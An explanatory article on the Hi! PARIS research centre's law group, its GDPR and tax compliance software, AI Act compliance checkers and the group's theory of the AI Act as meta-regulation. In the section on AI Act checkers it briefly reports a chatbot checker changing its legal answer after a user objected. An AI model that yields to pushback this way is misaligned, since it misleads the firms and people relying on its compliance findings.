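# Hi! PARIS research on AI law, regulation and the EU AI Act

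## The centre, its law researchers and the EU AI Act

Hi! PARIS is a French research centre for artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. HEC Paris, a business school, and Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a public group of engineering schools, created it in 2020. HEC Paris' page *Hi! PARIS* lists law among its fields of application, alongside finance, health and climate. The legal work comes mainly from a group around David Restrepo Amariles, a professor at HEC. The group builds software that checks whether documents and data flows comply with legal rules, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. It has also developed a theory of how law should govern AI. Building on that theory, it interprets the EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, as "meta-regulation", in which the state requires firms to build their own internal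 rules and controls, and supervises those.

### Founders, members and money

IP Paris and HEC Paris announced the centre on 15 September 2020. In their press kit, *Institut Polytechnique de Paris and HEC Paris launch a new Center* (2020), they promised to draw on 300 researchers already at the two schools and to recruit 30 professors and 150 doctoral students. The plan already included regulation as one of the "societal implications" of AI.

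At first, companies paid for everything. The founding sponsors were L'Oréal, Capgemini, Total, Kering and Rexel. The founders thought the centre should have 50 million euros a year. In return for funding, each sponsor got a seat on a Corporate Advisory Board, which discusses strategy with the management and reviews the annual business and financial report. A committee of academics selected the projects, and ten outside scholars, including the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi, were to advise on scientific policy and the award of chairs. The sponsors' interests could still influence the research indirectly. A call for doctoral projects in IP Paris' *HI! Paris is hiring, calls for fellowships and Collaborative projects are opened* (2021) encouraged applicants to consider data and questions of interest to the corporate donors, though this was not a condition of funding.

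On 22 May 2024, IP Paris (2024) announced that a consortium built on Hi! PARIS had won 70 million euros over five years in the French government's "IA Cluster" competition (IA is French for AI). The consortium included two national research bodies, Inria and the CNRS, as well as the École nationale des ponts et chaussées and the Université de Technologie de Troyes. According to the French Ministry of Culture's *France 2030 AI as an accelerator and differentiator for innovation*, nine clusters shared 360 million euros. The consortium's award comes to 14 million euros a year, less than a third of the budget the founders had hoped for. Companies still contribute, and Hi! PARIS now lists L'Oréal, Capgemini, TotalEnergies, Vinci and Schneider Electric as donors. It also lists Inria as a partner in its expertise, and the CNRS and the Troyes university as members since 2024.

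### The researchers and their partners

Restrepo Amariles took his doctorate in law at the Université libre de Bruxelles and has taught at HEC since 2014. According to HEC Paris' profile *David Restrepo Amariles*, he is an associate professor of artificial intelligence and law, has headed the department of business law and taxation since 2024, and holds a chair, named after the payments company Worldline, on the future of money. He is also a fellow of Hi! PARIS. Fellowships give researchers at the founding institutions an annual budget for salary, research, events or doctoral students.

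As a fellow, he leads the Smart Law Hub. SMART stands for scientific, mathematical, algorithmic, risk and technology. The name reflects a view that Restrepo Amariles and the computer scientist Michalis Vazirgiannis set out when they opened a symposium in December 2021. They argued that algorithms which guide decisions in markets and government are themselves a kind of norm, and that lawyers should study them as such. HEC Paris' *HEC Hosts First-ever Algorithmic Law & Society Symposium* reports that they saw such techniques already in use in taxation and banking. The hub looks more like a network across several institutions than a department of Hi! PARIS. Virginia Tech's *David Restrepo Amariles* places it at another institute, DATAIA, with him as co-director, and FARI, a Brussels AI institute, lists a Smart Law Hub at the Université libre de Bruxelles under Gregory Lewkowicz, one of his co-authors.

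Pablo Baquero, who teaches contract and technology law at HEC, is both a Hi! PARIS fellow and a member of the hub, according to HEC Paris' profile *Pablo M. Baquero*. Aurore Troussel wrote her doctorate on large digital platforms at HEC and the University of Montreal, and now advises companies on the AI Act and other EU rules from the Brussels office of the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. The firm's biography of her mentions no post at Hi! PARIS.

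The computer science comes largely from IP Paris. According to IP Paris, Vazirgiannis has led a data science chair named after the insurer AXA at École polytechnique since 2015. Nils Holzenberger of Télécom Paris studies how AI can find loopholes in tax law, according to the school. He wrote *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) on that subject with Restrepo Amariles and Peter Fratrič of HEC. Vazirgiannis and Holzenberger both belong to schools that helped found the centre, which is a looser tie than a fellowship.

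The same caution applies to Winston Maxwell, a law professor at Télécom Paris who writes on the regulation of AI. He gave the opening talk in a seminar series announced on behalf of HEC, Télécom Paris and École polytechnique, on whether human oversight of algorithmic decisions serves any purpose (Restrepo, 2022, *Law, Society & AI Research Seminar Series*). He also organised a conference on AI regulation with Restrepo Amariles in 2022. Télécom Paris describes him as director of its law and technology studies and coordinator of its programme on AI ethics, and IP Paris' *Winston Maxwell, member of the French Academy of Technologies* (2026) places him in the school's i3 laboratory. Neither source mentions a Hi! PARIS post, and his views are those of a colleague from a founding school, not the centre's.

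Restrepo Amariles's HEC profile lists four public partners he has worked with: the Cour de cassation (France's highest court for civil and criminal cases), the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, the Brussels-Capital Region and the European Commission. The private partners listed include the technology company Atos, the bank BNP Paribas, AXA, Worldline, the digital currency firm Circle, and the law firms Baker McKenzie and Dechert. He has also co-founded several start-ups and advises firms on digital transformation.

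Some of these firms are subject to the rules he studies. All of them handle personal data and so fall under the GDPR when they operate in Europe. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists scoring people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance as high-risk uses, and both are ordinary business for a bank and an insurer. Law firms earn fees by advising on both laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act and enforces part of it. None of this shows that a sponsor or partner changed a finding, and real contracts and court files are hard to get without such ties. But the ties give the researchers and their partners a shared interest in cheaper compliance, which is relevant when their work recommends compliance software.

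### Law for AI and AI for law

In this work, "AI and law" can mean the law that governs AI, including what a company must do before it sells a system and who is responsible for any harm it causes. It can also mean AI that helps people apply any kind of law, such as a program that looks for missing clauses in a contract. Baquero's profile describes his research as a "dual approach" covering both, since he asks how law should regulate technology and how engineers could design algorithms to comply with the law.

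*JuriBERT* (Douka, Abdine and colleagues, 2021), a project of École polytechnique and HEC, is a good example of AI that helps apply law. Claimants before the Cour de cassation file pleadings of 10 to 30 pages, and each must go to the right chamber and section of the court. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 6.3 gigabytes of French legal text, including decisions and pleadings from the court with the names removed. On the advice of a lawyer at the court, they gave the classifier only the paragraphs that begin with "alors que", which contain the information needed for sorting. One model with 42 million parameters chose the correct section out of eight in 83.95% of test cases. CamemBERT Base, a general French model with 110 million parameters and 138 gigabytes of training text, reached 83.22%. On the task of picking one of roughly 150 legal subjects, BARThez, another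 general model, did slightly better than JuriBERT (72.09% against 71.80%).

These differences are tiny, and the test tasks drew on data from the collection used for training. The experiment supports the fairly modest conclusion that, on a narrow legal task, a small model trained on the right texts can perform about as well as a larger one trained on over twenty times as much text. This is still useful for courts with little computing power.

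The two meanings overlap when a public body or a firm uses such a tool, because the tool then becomes an AI system that the law may govern. At the 2021 symposium, Restrepo Amariles asked whether an algorithm in a judge's position should have to reveal its code and decision rules, or whether a legal justification of its output is enough. Judges must give legal reasons for their decisions, but nobody asks them to reveal their thought processes.

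### The AI Act as adopted

Most governments had responded to the risks of AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The legal scholar Smuha (2025) notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the EU chose binding rules instead. The Act sets duties for each use of AI according to its risk. Most AI systems carry little or no risk and face few or no duties.

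The top category covers practices that the Act bans outright. The 2024 text listed eight, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools (with exceptions for medical and safety purposes). The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine, because a 2026 amendment bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026.

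High-risk systems, the category below banned practices, are lawful if they meet detailed requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose in one of eight areas listed in an annex to the Act, including education, policing, justice and employment. The annex covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Systems in these areas are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that only routes pleadings to a chamber, as JuriBERT does, would probably be exempt. Systems that profile people are never exempt, so a program that ranks applicants by their predicted performance stays high-risk.

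If a software company sells such a program to a retailer for shortlisting cashiers, the company is the provider because it develops the system, or commissions it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system professionally. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six categories of actor in the Act's definitions, including importers and distributors, and examines how one role can change into another. The retailer would take on the provider's duties if it put its own brand on the program or substantially modified it.

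The provider has the heavier duties. Before the sale it must set up a process to identify and reduce risks, check its training data for gaps and bias, write technical documentation, make the system record logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity and run a quality management system. It then carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the requirements. For recruitment software, the provider does this without an outside body. It signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark also found on toys and appliances, and enters the system in an EU database.

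The requirements are general, and the Act does not say how accurate a CV filter must be or how much bias is too much. Harmonised standards are meant to supply these details, so much of the law's practical content depends on them. European standards bodies, rather than the legislature, write these technical documents at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose another method, but must then show that the result complies.

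The retailer has to follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent staff to oversee the system. It must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and tell applicants if such a system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system, but an ordinary private recruiter does not have to.

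In April 2024, Alexia Gaudeul of the European Commission presented an experiment at the Smart Law Hub on how much human oversight protects applicants. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. According to the abstract in HEC Paris' *Research Seminar* (2024), they followed the advice in only 55% of cases, and no more often when it was fair. They tended to accept it when it matched their own preferences, which were mostly for candidates like themselves. The overseers thus failed to prevent discrimination in a setting close to the one the Act regulates, though the experiment does not show how trained staff with time and authority would do.

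For some systems, the Act imposes only transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, providers of systems that generate images, sound or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations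 (elementary calculations), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

Supervision follows the same division between systems and models. Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities for AI systems. When a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The Commission, through its AI Office, has exclusive power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers.

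| Rules | Example | Main supervisor | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | National authority | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| High-risk systems | Recruitment software | National authority | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | National authority | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% |

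The Act caps a company's fine at the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of its turnover, or at the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms under national supervision. For giving the authorities misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The Act set staggered dates for all these duties, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed some of those dates.

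## Software that checks legal compliance, 2020 to 2026

The group's first compliance software was Privatech, a prototype that checks privacy policies for GDPR problems. Restrepo Amariles, Clément Troussel and El Hamdani (2020), in *Compliance Generation for Privacy Documents under GDPR*, noted that most earlier tools served consumers or regulators, and wanted instead to help the firms that write the policies and those firms' lawyers.

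To find out what to automate, the researchers worked with two data protection managers at Atos and four lawyers in the Paris office of a large American law firm. The lawyers read each policy paragraph by paragraph and listed everything in it. They then compared the clauses with a spreadsheet of GDPR requirements, clauses that courts or authorities had struck down, and their own notes. Spotting missing information took the most time.

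### Keyword search, 2020

The prototype searched policies for keywords and sentences. Its database held 53 problematic clauses from real policies, 40 words that the lawyers considered problematic, and 43 clauses that French courts or the French data protection authority had held unlawful. The software also looked for missing mandatory information and scored readability, because the GDPR requires plain language. It gave the legal basis for each warning about a clause.

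The search rules had high recall but low precision, so they caught most problems but also raised many false alarms. Restrepo Amariles and colleagues gave no figures for Privatech but cited an earlier project, CLAUDETTE, which found 81% of vague clauses with a precision of 32%. At that rate, a lawyer has to dismiss about two false alarms for every real problem.

The main cause was that the search examined each sentence without its context. One policy stated that the firm "may collect, among other things, data that are necessary" to provide its services, and then listed each type of data and the service that required it. Without that list, the sentence looks too vague to be lawful.

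The law also changes and varies between countries. A higher court can overturn the ruling behind a clause's "unlawful" label in the database, and an authority in another member state may disagree with that ruling. A French clause that a judge struck down may not mean quite the same thing when translated into English.

### A language model and coded rules, 2021

*A combined rule-based and machine learning approach for automated GDPR compliance checking* (2021), by Rajaa El Hamdani, Restrepo Amariles, Troussel and three co-authors, describes the group's next checker, which has two modules. In the first, a language model extracts data practices from a privacy policy, such as what the firm collects and why. In the second, coded rules check whether the policy includes the information that the GDPR requires. A change in the law may therefore require only a new rule, without retraining the model.

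The researchers compared two methods for the first step and found that a text-to-text model did better than local classifiers. Each local classifier makes one small decision, such as whether a passage is about sharing data, and another then works out the details. A text-to-text model reads the passage and can write out both the broad category and the details.

They evaluated the full system on 30 privacy policies annotated by legal experts. The abstract includes no scores. The test set is small, so if one in ten policies lacks a certain piece of information, the set contains only three examples of that gap.

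Suppose an online shop's policy contains the sentence "We share your email address and order history with delivery companies so that they can bring you your parcel." The model would first label this as sharing with third parties and extract the types of data (contact details and purchases), the recipients (delivery companies) and the purpose (delivery). The rules would then compare these labels with Article 13 of the GDPR, which lists what a firm must tell people when it collects data from them.

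| Required information | In the clause? | Result if the rest of the policy adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Yes, delivery | Present |
| Recipients | Yes, delivery companies | Present |
| Legal basis | No | Missing |
| Storage period, or how the firm sets it | No | Missing |

The software has to apply the rules to the whole policy, because another clause may supply the missing items. If none does, it reports two gaps, which a lawyer can confirm by rereading the text.

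Suppose the shop adds "We keep your data for as long as necessary." The model extracts a statement about storage, which satisfies the rule, so the warning disappears. Customers still do not know how long the shop will keep their data, and a regulator would probably reject the wording. A stricter rule could require a number of months or a stated criterion, but someone would still have to judge whether the criterion is clear enough and the period justified.

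The text also doesn't show what the shop actually does. It may never delete anything, or it may sell the order histories to advertisers. A tool of this kind can therefore establish that a required statement is missing, unless the language model has overlooked it, but not that the firm does what the statement promises. *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies* (2021), by another team, calls a policy "complete" if it contains the mandatory information. The legal experts involved in that work regarded completeness as only a prerequisite for checking compliance.

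Large language models have since made such checks possible on a much larger scale. *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* (2025) uses a model to mark the exact words that address 21 transparency requirements, then a second pass to correct the first. The researchers collected 703,791 English-language policies and annotated 200 by hand. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) used GPT-5 to assess policies before and after a 2023 revision of Swiss privacy law, and found that compliance had increased. Both projects examine the policies that firms publish, so they have the same limitation as the 2021 system.

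### French legal text and expert annotations

Most language models for law were in English in 2021, while Privatech's unlawful clauses came from French decisions. JuriBERT, the French legal model that sorted pleadings for the Cour de cassation, helped address the shortage of French models. Douka and colleagues trained it in four sizes. The smallest, with 6 million parameters, chose the right section of the court in 81.58% of cases, 2.4 points below the best version. Always picking the largest category would have been right about 23% of the time. The largest version, with 110 million parameters, did worse than the one with 15 million, perhaps because limited hardware forced the team to train it on smaller batches.

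The team also trained two models on the court's pleadings alone. These scored 0.01 and 0.04 percentage points higher than models of the same size trained on the wider legal collection, gains far too small to support the team's conclusion that they performed better. JuriBERT is a component for legal software rather than a compliance checker.

Experts must mark many examples before such a model can learn to check compliance. This is expensive, and the Privatech team had already warned that annotators need a shared understanding of what makes a clause unlawful. *Ant* (2024), which Restrepo Amariles wrote with Gyory, Lewkowicz and Bersini, presents annotation software for regulatory compliance. Its subtitle describes the software as "process aware", so it is meant to fit the procedures of the organisation that uses it.

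HEC Paris also lists a forthcoming paper on GDPR120Q, a corpus of annotated questions and answers about privacy compliance. The 2021 system could check only requirements that had been coded as rules. A corpus like GDPR120Q could help train or test a model that answers a compliance officer's own questions, although fluent answers can still be legally wrong.

### Testing the rules themselves

*Rules2Lab* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) uses simulation to look for gaps that let a firm follow every rule and still cause the harm the rules were meant to prevent. It connects rules written in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts and logical rules, to Gymnasium, a toolkit for training software agents by trial and error.

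In their case study, an agent in a simulated data marketplace tries to obtain sensitive data. It succeeds if it can infer something similar enough to the private data, even without direct access. A second program then examines examples of breaches and derives a new rule to prevent them, a technique called inductive logic programming. The researchers add this rule to the Prolog code. They describe their results as preliminary.

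In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, the same three researchers applied this approach to tax. They chose the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a well-known scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. A company based in Ireland but managed from Bermuda licensed intellectual property to a Dutch company, which licensed it on to the companies that dealt with customers. The scheme exploited differences between national rules on where a company is located, and Dutch arrangements with low-tax jurisdictions.

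The simulation starts with an American company that owns a patent and earns a fixed revenue in each of four countries, from $700 million in the United States to $30 million in Ireland. The company can create subsidiaries and license or transfer the patent. The program tries many sequences of these actions and calculates the tax for each. All plans that cover the four countries are economically equivalent, so without loopholes they should leave roughly the same profit after tax.

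The plans' profits fell into distinct groups. Plans in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch tax provisions 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. The researchers then defined avoidance plans by a profit threshold and had a program derive rules to identify them. The rules were 98.1% accurate, and 83.3% of the plans they flagged were avoidance plans.

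The accuracy figure makes the rules look better than they were, because avoidance plans were rare. The paper also reports that the rules caught 99.4% of avoidance plans and correctly cleared 67.0% of the others, but these two figures are consistent with its other scores only if they are swapped. The rules probably missed about a third of the avoidance plans.

The prototype rediscovered a famous scheme from laws that the researchers had selected with that scheme in mind, but it has not yet found an unknown one. The researchers said the main bottleneck was translating legal text into code, because even the larger language models they tried in early 2025 did not do it well enough. Anyone who codes the rules must also choose between interpretations, and the results hold only for the interpretation they choose.

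### From documents to data flows

None of these tools checks what happens to personal data once a firm passes it on. A shop may send customer records to a cloud company, which uses its own subcontractors. The Privatech team had found that companies may be unable to verify whether subcontractors' practices match their own policies. The 2021 paper called this sequence of firms the data supply chain and set out the aim of extending its method to other documents along the chain.

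In *The Compliance Gap in Data Supply Chains*, which HEC Paris lists as forthcoming, Restrepo Amariles, Baquero and nine co-authors consider contract specification languages and smart contracts as compliance technologies. A contract specification language expresses who owes what to whom, and by when, in a form that software can analyse for contradictions or breaches. A smart contract is a program that carries out agreed terms automatically. It could, for instance, cut off a subcontractor's access to customer records on the day the contract ends.

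The program would directly control some of the firm's conduct, which a check of its privacy policy cannot do. But it would control only the systems connected to it. If the subcontractor has already copied the records elsewhere, cutting off access will not delete the copy. A duty such as "delete after 30 days" is easy to code, but a vague one such as "take appropriate security measures" is hard because someone has to decide what is appropriate.

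### Checkers for the AI Act

The group built its compliance checkers for the GDPR. None of the publications that HEC Paris lists for Restrepo Amariles presents or tests a tool for checking compliance with the AI Act. The two-step method might also work for the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must write, since software could look for missing parts. But deciding whether a recruitment system is accurate enough would require test results and an agreed threshold.

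Other organisations already offer AI Act checkers. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) evaluated 12 of the 45 checkers they had inspected in September 2025, and recorded which of 18 articles of the Act each one covers. Eight of the 12 are questionnaires, two are chatbots and two analyse documentation or the results of model tests. One questionnaire, run by a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

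| Subject in the AI Act | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk | 10 |
| Transparency duties | 9 |
| Provider's duties | 6 |
| Data governance | 5 |
| Deployer's duties | 5 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 3 |

Most tools can identify recruitment software as high-risk, but far fewer address the compliance work that follows, partly because some are designed only to classify systems. A short questionnaire can establish what a system is for, but checking data governance requires evidence about the data and how the firm handles it.

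The researchers also ran six scenarios through the eight questionnaires, including CV screening, emotion recognition at work and a spam filter. On average, 65% of the sentences in the 48 reports contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The figure for the European Commission's checker was 83%. Some hedging is justified because the Act's duties depend on facts that a questionnaire may not have collected, but the reports often didn't identify which fact was missing or how it would change the answer. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identified the user's role, such as provider or deployer, although the duties depend on it.

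Some answers were wrong or unstable. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer after the user objected. The researchers saw no tool that checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent, so a firm could obtain a lighter classification by leaving out facts. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance" and recommend the tools only for initial orientation. They did not establish a definitive legal answer for every scenario, so their study measures coverage and clarity better than error rates.

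*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder task of judging whether a described system meets a specific requirement. It cites estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. Real technical documentation is rarely public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the AI Act, on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

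Six people with legal training scored the excerpts' probability of compliance from 1 to 5, with three people scoring each excerpt. Ten language models then did the same task. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement with the median was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The weakest, o3 mini, reached 0.624 and gave a more favourable score than the experts in 54% of cases. Newer models have since replaced both and may well do better.

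The experts agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.651 on a related but not directly comparable scale. For one credit-scoring system, they scored compliance with the risk management article at 1, 5 and 5. Matching their median score is therefore an uncertain measure of correctness, especially where the law is vague. The breaches may also have been easier to detect than real ones, because a language model wrote them on request, whereas a real provider has an incentive to present its system well.

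The benchmark also treats each excerpt as a true description of the system, whereas in practice a checker would need some way to verify it. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that an automated inspector needs information that is complete, up to date and verifiable. Training data often come from outside suppliers, and confidentiality may prevent direct inspection. Verifying such data remotely is still an open problem. Marino and Lane consider a false finding of compliance especially serious because it leaves the defect in place and exposes the firm to penalties and other people to harm.

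## From algorithmic regulation to the AI Act as meta-regulation, 2022 to 2025

While building its compliance checkers, the group worked on its theory of AI regulation, which started from the idea that an algorithm can work like a legal rule.

### Algorithms as legal rules

Tim O'Reilly, an American technology publisher, coined the term "algorithmic regulation" in 2013. Scholars first used it for regulation that works through algorithms, and later also for the regulation of algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence Risks and Algorithmic Regulation* (Fortes, Baquero and Restrepo Amariles, 2022) uses it in both senses. A bank's credit program regulates customers by deciding who gets a loan, and an authority can regulate the program by auditing it.

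They draw on Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar who studied what law does in practice, to explain why a program can count as law. For Llewellyn, a legal rule contains a command and a predicted consequence in a concrete case. The credit program has a similar structure. It may require a score of at least 600 and refuse anyone below that, so applicants can foresee the result, much as they could under a statute.

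Fortes and colleagues treat audits and court rulings on algorithms as part of algorithmic regulation, because people should be able to challenge a program that functions as a rule as they would a rule. They also acknowledge that audits can fail. Volkswagen's cars, for example, contained software that detected laboratory tests and changed how the engine ran to keep emissions within legal limits during the test.

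One weakness of comparing code to law is that a driver can break the speed limit to reach a hospital and justify it afterwards, but not in a car that enforces the limit by itself. Fortes and colleagues describe such cars but do not discuss what drivers would lose.

They also use the idea of SMART law, which Restrepo Amariles and Lewkowicz had introduced in a 2020 article on finance. The acronym, also used in the name of the Smart Law Hub, describes several trends: lawmakers' greater reliance on scientific evidence, the use of statistics and rankings to compare legal systems, software that analyses data and enforces rules, risk management, and new technology such as blockchains. Fortes and colleagues conclude that old distinctions, including those between hard and soft law and between code and legal rules, are becoming redundant or obsolete. This goes too far, at least for the AI Act, because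 an authority can fine a provider for breaching the Act but not for ignoring a voluntary technical standard.

### The prudential test

A program might also help a judge or regulator apply the law. Fortes and colleagues proposed a "prudential test" of whether it is fit to do so, modelled on Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, and then a machine replaces one of them. In the legal version, an impartial spectator puts legal questions to a layperson and a trained lawyer and tries to identify the lawyer. A machine then takes the lawyer's place, and does well if it appears to think like a lawyer.

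The machine would have to meet four demands. Its output must be evidence-based, so the machine must gather and take in the relevant facts. The output must be justifiable, meaning that its grounds are visible and the people affected can contest them, for example by appeal. It must be reasonable, which lawyers judge by standards such as proportionality and fairness. And it must be prudent, like a judge who considers the institutional setting, shows patience and accepts compromise.

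Fortes and colleagues think that justification would be very hard in practice and that prudence might be extremely difficult to encode. Their example is neural networks that played the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* and never learned a patient plan for avoiding the ghosts. They also doubt that the quality of a decision is all that matters, because a society may want a human judge even if a machine decides equally well.

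They did not run the test or specify its questions, scoring method or pass mark. The game also fits the four demands poorly, because a spectator who sees only typed answers can judge whether they sound like a lawyer's, but not whether the machine took its facts from the case file or invented them. The article appeared in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Language models now write fluent legal answers, so passing for a lawyer in a typed conversation would prove little about evidence or prudence. The demands are more useful as separate criteria, each with its own check. For instance, an evaluator could compare the stated facts with the file and see whether the reasons survive an appeal.

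### Accountability and proportionality

In *Promises and limits of law for a human-centric artificial intelligence* (2023), Restrepo Amariles and Baquero turned to EU policy while the AI Act was still a proposal. They argued that the EU's "human-centric" approach, under which AI should serve people and respect their rights, focused too much on the design stage and was too market-driven. A hiring program that was fair in the developer's tests may become unfair when a customer uses it on a different group of applicants. And if a law's main purpose is to let products circulate, it may give less weight to the rights of the people affected.

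They proposed accountability over a system's whole life cycle and an explicit proportionality test. Under such a test, a measure that limits a right must be suitable for its aim, no milder measure must be sufficient, and the benefit must justify the harm. For example, a retailer that wants to rank applicants by their social media posts would have to show that the posts predict performance at the till, that a short trial shift would not work as well, and that the gain justifies the intrusion.

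The final Act provides some life-cycle accountability. In *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025), Lea Ossmann-Magiera and Lisa Markschies explain that the requirements for high-risk systems apply throughout a system's life, including after the sale. Deployers also have duties, and authorities can act against a system already on the market. But the main check still takes place before the sale. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained much of this, so its presence in the final Act is not evidence that the 2023 article had any influence.

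The Act has no general proportionality test for the use of a system. The closest it comes is allowing police to use live facial recognition only where "strictly necessary" for listed aims such as finding missing persons. Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which involves identifying the people at risk and planning countermeasures, but they need not show that a milder method would fail. Data protection law may still require the retailer to justify its use of social media posts, while the AI Act would mainly require it to use the ranking program properly.

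### The AI Act as meta-regulation

In the same volume, which grew out of a conference in Trier in September 2024, Restrepo Amariles and Aurore Troussel argue that calling the Act "risk-based" is too simple. Lawmakers and most commentators use the term because the Act's duties increase with the danger of a system. Restrepo Amariles and Troussel divide the systems and models covered by the debate into six categories, from banned practices to systems with no duties, and find strict risk management requirements in only two: high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk. Ordinary general-purpose models also have duties, although the Act does not treat them as especially dangerous.

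According to Restrepo Amariles and Troussel, the Act uses two standards to determine how much risk is acceptable: seven principles for trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, and fundamental rights, which the Act mentions more than a hundred times. They conclude that the Act combines risk-based, principles-based and rights-based regulation. The evidence that it is rights-based is stronger than the evidence that it is principles-based, because the principles are not binding and appear only in the preamble.

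They describe how the Act regulates using a "pyramid" by the American scholars Cary Coglianese and Evan Mendelson (2010), which orders types of regulation by how much discretion each leaves to firms. Conventional regulation leaves the least, since the state prescribes what to do, such as fitting a certain filter to a chimney. Self-regulation leaves the most. Meta-regulation is in between, because the state requires controls but lets the firm design them.

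Restrepo Amariles and Troussel write that the Act refrains from specifying exact requirements for AI systems. This fits the duty to manage risks, but the Act also contains conventional commands, such as the bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, and the duty to keep logs for at least six months. Later in the chapter, they describe the Act more accurately as a combination of conventional regulation and meta-regulation.

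### A recruitment software provider

The company that wants to sell a retailer software for shortlisting cashiers again helps to illustrate the thesis. Article 9 of the Act requires the company to set up a risk management system. If its tests show that the software marks down people with gaps in their employment history, which affects mothers more than other applicants, the Act does not prescribe a remedy. The company has to assess the harm, choose a solution, such as removing the gaps from the data, test the software again, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

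Article 17 makes this work routine by requiring a quality management system. The company writes down its procedures for design, testing and data, and sets out who is responsible for them. For the conformity assessment, it checks this system and its technical documentation against the Act. The CE mark therefore records the company's own conclusion and does not mean that an authority has approved the software.

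| Who is outside the company | Role | When |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | Write standards that the company may follow, but do not inspect it | Before the sale |
| Notified bodies (approved outside assessors) | None for recruitment software; they assess some other high-risk systems | Before the sale |
| The retailer | Oversees the software's use and keeps the logs | During use |
| Applicants | Can ask the retailer to explain a decision and can complain to the authority | After a decision |
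| Market surveillance authority | Can examine the software and its documentation, and order corrections or a withdrawal | Mainly after the sale |

No outsider has to examine the software before the retailer uses it on applicants. This supports the description of the Act as meta-regulation and shows how much depends on the company's honesty and skill. The authority can step in later if the software presents a risk, even if it meets every requirement. But the authority has to learn of the problem first, and a rejected applicant usually cannot tell that the software marks down a whole group.

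### Comparison with two other EU laws

Restrepo Amariles and Troussel also find meta-regulation in the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. All three laws require firms to build internal controls, but the controls differ.

| Law | What the firm must set up | Who checks it, apart from the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Measures to protect personal data, and an independent data protection officer if it handles sensitive data or data on a large scale | Certification bodies, if the firm chooses to apply |
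| Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms | A separate compliance function that works with top management | Independent auditors, every year and at the platform's expense |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | A quality management system, with no compulsory compliance department | The provider itself or a notified body |

They conclude that the AI Act gives firms more freedom to organise compliance, because it focuses on the product. Their concept of "meta-regulation" does not indicate how strict a law is, since it covers both a law that requires yearly outside audits and one that lets most high-risk providers assess themselves.

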